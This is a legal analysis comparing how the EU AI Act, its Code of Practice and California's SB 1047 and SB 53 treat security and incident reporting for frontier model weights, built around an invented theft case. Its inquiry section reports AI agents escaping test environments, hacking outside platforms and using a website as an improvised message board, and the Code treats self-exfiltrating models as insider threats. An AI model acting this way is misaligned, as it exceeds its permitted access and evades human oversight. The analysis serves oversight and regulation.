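# Protecting frontier AI model weights: the EU AI Act compared with California's SB 1047

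## The two laws and the models they cover

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) both address the theft of advanced AI models, among much else. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. SB 1047 would have placed a comparable duty on the developers of very large models and let California's Attorney General sue those who breached it. The state's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later, so only the European duty is in force.

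The main thing a developer has to protect under either text is the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up most of the model, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful outputs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". European documents usually call the same numbers parameters. Training them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are computer files that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without paying for the training.

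Theft of this sort differs from misuse of a model through its developer's own service. The service runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. A thief runs the copy on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, update it or switch it off. The thief can also train the copy further to remove its safeguards. SB 1047's shutdown requirement reflected this limit. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the definition covered only training runs and those models and copies "controlled by a developer". The requirement would not have covered stolen copies, so developers would have had to prevent the theft itself.

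### Status of the two texts

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these providers, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

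The Act states its security duty in one line. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Act's class for the most capable models) to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice covers the Article 55 duties in more detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

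Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. Following such a standard would create a presumption that the provider complies, so far as the standard covers the duty, but following the Code creates no such presumption. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but the AI Office could still find a particular signatory's protections inadequate.

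Most of the large Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No other signature is marked as partial, so the other big developers presumably accepted that chapter along with the rest. A smaller firm's signature is weaker evidence that it accepted the chapter because, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the chapter is optional for providers that neither have a systemic-risk model in development nor intend to build one.

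Meta refused to sign the Code, as *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reported in July 2025, and it is still missing from the Commission's list of signatories. Providers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55. If they also have no harmonised standard to follow, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta would therefore have to justify its security measures without relying on the Code for any model that Article 55 covers.

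*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, and some coverage described it as a delay. It left Article 55 unchanged, since its list of changes goes from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6). The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, likewise concluded that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

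The change to Article 56(6) affects the Code. In the original wording, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The new paragraph omits that power and has the Commission assess whether codes are adequate and publish the result. Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", although Article 56(6) no longer contains an approval procedure. The Commission's finding of adequacy presumably now takes the place of approval.

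Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the State Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is mostly about which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he worried that the bill could harm innovation. He agreed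 with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted.

In explaining his veto, Newsom mentioned neither model theft nor the bill's cybersecurity duty, so the veto is poor evidence of what he thought of either. His complaint about size bears on weight security indirectly, since a size threshold determines whose weights the law protects. His complaint about deployment does not apply well to theft, because a thief chooses where to run a stolen copy, even if the developer sells the model only for harmless office work. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that AI companies' voluntary promises cannot be enforced and seldom serve the public well.

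### Which models each law covers

Both texts use the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is likely to be. They measure computation in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They set different thresholds and attach different consequences to crossing them.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are located, as the European Commission has explained. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which affects how the Act treats unreleased weights.

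A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. According to a recital on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the cumulative total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on additional data), so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

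The provider can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must use the model's capabilities to show that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of parameters, its training data, its number of users and the tools it can reach.

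Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives providers two weeks to notify the AI Office after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity for a large training run well in advance, so they may have to notify the office before the weights are final.

The 10^25 threshold is disputed. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. By then, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

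SB 1047's test was narrower and more mechanical. Until 2027, a "covered model" would have been one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have reasonably assessed that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The bill had no provision for exempting a model above both thresholds on the grounds that it was harmless, or for designating a dangerous model below them. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing threshold each year, while the $100 million threshold would have stayed, adjusted for inflation. Newsom's point about small but dangerous models therefore applies more strongly to SB 1047 than to the AI Act, where designation at least partly addresses it.

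Two examples show how far apart the tests are:

- **A model trained from scratch with 5×10^25 operations.** This is five times the European threshold, so the AI Act presumes systemic risk. It is half of California's figure, and SB 1047 would not have covered it at any price.
- **A model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $200 million.** This is twenty times the European threshold and twice each of the Californian ones, so it meets both tests. Had cheaper chips brought the cost down to $80 million, SB 1047 would have missed it, while its position under the AI Act would be the same.

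The first result holds only for a model trained from scratch, because SB 1047 had separate thresholds for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model and become its developer. The bill could therefore have applied to a model fine-tuned with 5×10^25 operations. The EU AI Act itself has no equally precise rule, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

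SB 1047 also had a category below the fine-tuning threshold, the "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy counted if the tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. The cost condition would have left a gap, because a thief who wanted only to strip out the safeguards would probably spend far less, and the fine-tuned copy would then not be a derivative under that heading. In the $200 million example, each million dollars buys 10^24 operations, so $10 million buys 10^25, a twentieth of the original training. The state could have tried another heading, for example by arguing that a copy connected to hacking tools was "combined with other software", but the bill's definitions did not settle the point.

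### An invented case

An invented case lets us compare the two laws on the same facts. A developer trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million, and offers it to customers in both California and the EU. Someone then uses a contractor's account to copy the weights out of the developer's secure storage. The developer's service keeps running as usual, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Thirty days later, attackers use an altered copy of the model in a cyberattack on a power grid, and the attack does $600 million of damage.

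## How well the weights must be protected

In the invented case, someone copied a model's weights through a contractor's account. Even good security sometimes fails, so the theft alone would not prove that the developer had broken either law. The AI Act requires "adequate" protection, and SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protection. A regulator or court would have to decide how strong the protections should have been and which attackers they should have stopped.

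### The European duty

Recital 115 gives some idea of what Article 55(1)(d) means by "adequate" protection. Recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft as threats to guard against. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with measures such as cybersecurity policies and controls on digital and physical access. It does not specify how capable a thief providers should expect.

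The Code of Practice is more specific. In Commitment 6, signatories promise to secure their models well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are "acceptable". The security a model needs therefore depends on what a thief could do with it. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk in a Framework, the document describing how it manages its models' risks.

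### Which attackers a provider must plan for

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections should withstand. Signatories write their own goals, but each goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors". It must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

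The Code's glossary sets the minimum capability of outside attackers at roughly that of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. They also include AI models, since a model might copy its own weights out of storage.

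The theft in the invented case probably falls within this minimum. If the contractor stole the weights, the contractor was an insider threat. If criminals stole the contractor's password, they were outsiders who began without access, and the provider should have planned for them unless they had far more resources than the glossary describes.

For comparison, the Code points to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and identified 38 ways to attack a developer in order to steal weights. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand:

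- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks.
- SL2: professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

The Code does not require any of these levels. Signatories only have to tell the AI Office how far their measures align with international standards or other guidance, and RAND's report is the only example the Code names. The Code's minimum seems closest to SL3, because a ten-person team working on one target for months is a more serious threat than SL2 covers, and SL2 leaves out insiders altogether. Foreign intelligence services mostly belong to SL4 and SL5, so a provider would have to include them only if they count as "other expected threat actors".

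The experts RAND consulted agreed more about what weaker attackers could do than about what the strongest could do. They also disagreed about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders. RAND's levels are therefore more reliable near the Code's minimum than at the top of the scale.

### The measures in the Code

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to put in place the protections they need to meet their Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4, which pairs each measure with an objective. Some of these measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering, software updates and rules on removable media. The rules on removable media matter because, as RAND notes, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

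The provider must also keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, since it can't spot an extra copy without knowing where the legitimate ones are. Its systems must raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the provider doesn't manage. In the invented case, that alert might have exposed the theft while it was in progress.

The provider must encrypt stored and transmitted weights to at least 256-bit security and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to protect them. This encryption doesn't help while the model is running, because the processor needs the weights unencrypted. For that stage the Code requires confidential computing, but only "as appropriate". In confidential computing, the hardware isolates the weights from the rest of the machine and can prove which software is handling them, so even an administrator of the machine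 should be unable to read them.

Signatories must also limit access to the weights to people and programs they have explicitly authorised, and check those permissions at least every six months. Security reviews must cover the software interfaces to the weights, and signatories must harden these interfaces, for instance by capping how much data can leave through them. A cap can work well because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

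The provider must guard against insiders by running background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, and by training staff to recognise and report threats. It must run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. It must also test its defences through red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, and periodically test the integrity of its personnel.

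These measures do not all come from one RAND level:

| Protection | What the Code requires | Where it first appears in RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking copies of the weights | A secure register of devices and locations | SL2 |
| Interfaces that resist copying | Hardened interfaces and few people with other access | SL3 |
| Protection against insiders | Background checks, training and integrity tests | SL3, as an insider threat programme |
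| Confidential computing | As appropriate | SL4, when available |
| Outside security reviews | Where internal expertise is inadequate | SL2, mandatory |

The most surprising difference is in the last row. RAND's second-lowest level already requires outside reviews, while a signatory with a good internal security team can do without them. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so falling short of them would not in itself breach the Code, but it would give the AI Office a reason to ask how the provider knows that its defences work.

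A provider can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its infrastructure is unusual. It might keep its encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware. It must justify the substitute in its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and protections and which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market.

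According to RAND, voluntary security policies like those Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, before the Code, often specified which attackers a model should withstand, but as of 2024 they contained no concrete plans for security measures. The Code now requires signatories to outline in their Frameworks which measures they would need at each tier of risk. The AI Office gets the full text, but the public may get only a summary, and signatories can remove details that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

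### The dispute over prescriptive lists

Industry objected to detailed security requirements while the Code was still in draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* called the draft's expectations for protecting stored weights "overly prescriptive" and recommended measures based on risk and outcomes, with the detail left to technical standards where feasible. Two pages of Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), indicate that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economy ministry in February 2025.

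The final Code largely meets this objection. It keeps a detailed list of measures, but providers can substitute other methods that meet its objectives, and they can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. Following the list is still easier, because a provider that departs from it must justify the alternative.

Trade associations had mixed views of the final text, though they were commenting on the Code as a whole. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, saw "additional flexibility" in it, as Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, found it simpler than the early drafts but complained that some duties were extensive and vaguely worded. RAND noted that a company can follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive one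 can distract it from its own weaknesses.

### SB 1047's standard

Section 22603(a)(1) of SB 1047 would have required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to, misuse of, or unsafe modification of the model and all derivatives they controlled. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

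The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, able to combine digital attacks, physical intrusion and deception. Such an adversary typically tries to establish itself inside an organisation's systems to extract information or disrupt operations. The definition does not mention governments, but security specialists commonly use the term for state-backed groups, and RAND gives state actors as its example.

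This did not require developers to be able to stop every foreign intelligence service. RAND lists serious breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A draft standard for RAND's highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. A court could hardly have found a developer's protections unreasonable just because a state had defeated them, but it could have if the developer had never planned for such an attack.

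The bill listed no technical measures comparable to those in Appendix 4. Developers would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. They would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would implement the required safeguards, including the cybersecurity protections. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance, and the developer would have had to review the protocol each year.

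Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and the Attorney General could have requested the full version. From 1 January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess compliance with all of section 22603, including the security duty, identify any failures and examine the company's internal controls. They would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

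### Which text demands more

SB 1047 set a higher standard than the Code for which attackers a developer must guard against. Suppose a developer follows every measure in Appendix 4, sets its Security Goal at the Code's minimum, and loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Under the Code, it could argue that this attacker was outside its goal. The AI Office might answer that the maker of one of the world's most capable models should expect states to try to steal it, but the Code does not settle the point. Under SB 1047, the developer could not have excluded such attackers, so it would have had to argue that its protections were reasonable despite the theft.

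The Code requires more than SB 1047 on particular measures. For example, a signatory that kept no register of the copies of its model weights would have to adopt a substitute that achieved the same objective, and justify it. Under SB 1047, California would have had to show that reasonable protections included a register, perhaps by pointing to other developers' practice or to the company's own protocol.

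SB 1047 was also stricter about outside checks, since it would have required a yearly audit however good the developer's own security team was. The audit would have checked compliance, but the bill did not expressly require auditors to test the defences by attempting a break-in, although a state agency would have issued rules for the audits. The Code lists frequent red-teaming, but only "as appropriate", and the provider's own staff can do it. For a large developer with a strong security team, the bill would probably have provided better evidence that the developer was keeping its promises, while the Code gives a regulator more specific promises to check.

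### When the duty begins and ends

SB 1047 would have required developers to have protections for the weights in place before they began training a model, and to re-evaluate those protections every year. The bill set no end date for them.

Commitment 6 applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, until the provider makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. It exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover more models. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, and a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at finding software flaws might still be worth stealing. SB 1047 had no such exemption.

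The AI Act may not apply as early in a model's development as the Code does, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the Act's scope. If the thief in the invented case had struck a week before the model's launch, the developer could have argued that Article 55 did not yet apply, even though it was about to release the same weights. If a company never released a model and used it only for its own research, the exclusion might last indefinitely.

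Other parts of the Act suggest a narrower exclusion. Recital 115 refers to protection "along the entire model lifecycle", although the words "if appropriate" come just before. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114* page, providers should evaluate their models particularly before first placing them on the market, which would be odd if no duties applied until then. But recitals can't override the definition. Signatories of the Code have promised to protect weights during development, but the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, so it is unclear whether the Commission could penalise a company for breaking that promise before release.

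### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission's questions to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

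OpenAI and Anthropic have faced closer scrutiny because of two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with some independence, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

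The inquiry concerns agents that left their test environments, not stolen weights. The two problems overlap because the Code treats a model that might copy its own weights as an insider threat and lists sandboxes as a protection against it. The legal question is also similar. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes model testing from the Act, while people familiar with the inquiry have said that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

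As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

Even if the Commission wins, the ruling may not settle when the duty to protect weights begins. Article 55(1)(b), on risk assessment, expressly covers risks from a model's development, but Article 55(1)(d), on cybersecurity, doesn't mention development. A broad ruling that the exemption does not cover internal testing would help bring unreleased weights within the Act, but a ruling based on the wording of the risk-assessment duty might leave them outside it.

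## What must be reported after a theft or leak

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights can't get the copy back, but it can warn the authorities, who could then look for the thief and alert likely targets, such as power companies. A warning helps most before anyone uses the copy, so it matters whether a law requires developers to report the theft itself or only the harm that follows.

### The AI Act's definition

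Article 55(1)(c), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. Point 49 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

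- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers only incidents that lead to harm, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone fits it badly. The AI Office could argue that the theft seriously harms the provider's property, but copying leaves the original weights intact. The definition also refers to an AI system, and weights in storage are only part of one. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", but copying files out of storage is not obviously development or use.

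The definition fits much better once someone uses the stolen copy to do serious damage. The word "indirectly" makes it hard for the provider to argue that the thief's actions break the causal link, and the recital does not limit "use" to the provider's own customers.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models, so it does not settle how the definition applies to a theft.

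### The Code's deadlines

The Code of Practice mentions the theft of weights by name. In Measure 9.3, Samwald and colleagues set a deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
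| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the result, so they can't wait for a full investigation. But if nobody notices a theft, the period never starts, which is another reason for the copying alerts in Appendix 4.

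The Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised people taking weights from secure storage and models copying themselves out of it. It is less clear whether the definition covers an authorised employee uploading the weights to a public website by mistake, since no unauthorised person has taken them from secure storage. The upload might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach, because exfiltration is only one example.

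The Code's glossary creates a larger problem because the Act's definition prevails wherever the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that a theft without further harm is only a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting one on its own.

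The AI Office could reply that Measure 9.3 lists exfiltration separately from death, damage and disruption, which would make little sense if a theft counted only after it caused one of those harms. The Code's measures are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office's reading of what signatories have promised therefore seems better. The signatory's argument would be stronger if the Commission tried to penalise it for not reporting a theft, because the Commission would then have to show a breach of the Act itself.

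A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has not promised to report within five days. It has only the Act's definition of a serious incident and its requirement to report "without undue delay" to go by.

### What the reports must contain

Under Measure 9.2, the initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The signatory must note in the report any of this information it doesn't yet have.

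Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The analysis should identify the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, a requirement that suits misuse better than theft. It should also cover failures of the signatory's protections, and there the signatory would explain how a thief got in.

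The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident is "resolved" once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This test is hard to apply to a theft. The signatory could close the security gap and argue that it can do nothing more, while the AI Office could answer that the risk remains as long as the thief has a working copy. If the AI Office took that position, the updates might continue for years.

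On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template that follows the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compared this to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions. It cautioned, however, that it was not yet clear whether the principle would hold in practice.

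### Early practice

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that providers may read the duty narrowly. The company told the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which independent security researchers had made public. The researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw.

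OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there may have been no harm to report. A provider that discovers a theft before anyone has used the copy might also be unsure whether there was any harm to report, though the Code does name exfiltration. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says companies decide for themselves how, when and what to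 report.

### SB 1047's 72-hour report

SB 1047 would have required some reports before anyone was hurt. Under section 22603(g), the developer would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

SB 1047 listed theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of model weights as possible incidents, so it covered accidental leaks more clearly than the Code does. But a listed event would have counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from specified causes, or comparably grave harm.

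The developer would often already have had evidence of whether a theft raised the risk of a critical harm. Before releasing a model, it would have had to test whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such a harm, and to keep the results. A developer whose tests showed this capability could hardly have denied that a theft raised the risk, but one whose tests showed the model lacked it could have argued that it owed no report.

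Under SB 1047, the details of the theft would have mattered too. Copying encrypted weights without the keys might not have increased the risk. Under the Code, the same theft would probably still count as exfiltration, because the definition covers any unauthorised transfer of weights from secure storage.

Section 22603(g) did not specify what a report had to contain, and it required no updates. The Attorney General would have heard about a theft two days sooner than the AI Office does under the Code, but might have learned much less from the report.

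### What California adopted instead

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Senator Wiener's bills. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must describe their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased". It could mean the weights of models not yet launched, or any weights not made public. The second reading would cover far more, since the weights of most commercial models stay private after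 launch.

SB 53 requires these developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not require the practices in those frameworks to be reasonable or adequate, so a developer that makes only vague promises about security has fewer specific commitments it could breach.

The reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments to the bill added this condition. A theft that kills or injures no one is therefore not reportable under this heading, however dangerous the stolen model is.

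The developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

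SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include exfiltration that results in damage to property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the company's duty to report.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, as SB 1047 would have done. Like SB 53, it will require them to publish safety frameworks.

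### The invented case as a timeline

Suppose the developer in the invented case has signed the Code and discovers the theft on day 0. The grid attack happens on day 30, and investigators trace it to the model the same day. The table shows the deadline for each possible report if both Californian bills were law.

| Due by | Report | Condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | SB 1047: the theft | Only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
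| Day 5 | The Code: the theft | The developer might call it a near miss |
| Day 31 | SB 53: warning to an authority | Only if the incident is reportable and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Day 32 | The Code: the grid attack | Only if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Day 33 | The Code: first update on the theft | Assumes an initial report on day 5 and an unresolved incident |
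| Day 33 | SB 1047: the grid attack | Doubtful, because the developer does not control the copy |
| Day 35 | The Code: the grid attack | If the two-day deadline does not apply |
| Day 45 | SB 53: the theft and its results | Only if someone died or was injured |

The Code's deadline for reporting the attack depends on whether the disruption was "irreversible". If the attack destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, the two-day limit probably applies. If the operator restored power within hours, the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible, but it would still have to report by day 35 because Measure 9.3 also lists cyberattacks as serious breaches. A provider that had not signed the Code would have to report the attack "without undue delay", since $600 million of damage is surely serious harm to property. However, it might have said nothing for the first 30 days.

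It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have required a second report. The duty covered incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the attackers controlled the altered copy. The state could have argued that the attack was part of an incident that began with the theft of the covered model's own weights. But if the developer had already reported the theft, section 22603(g) did not require it to add anything. If it had not reported the theft because it thought the risk had not increased, the attack would have given it good reason to believe otherwise, and it would then have had to report the theft by day 33.

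SB 53 might not require a report. If the attack damaged property but injured nobody, the theft would not meet the condition of death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises also counts, but property damage must exceed $1 billion from a single incident, and this attack did $600 million. If a hospital patient died because of the blackout, the theft would probably become reportable, and the developer would have until day 45 to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

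## Who answers for harm done with stolen weights

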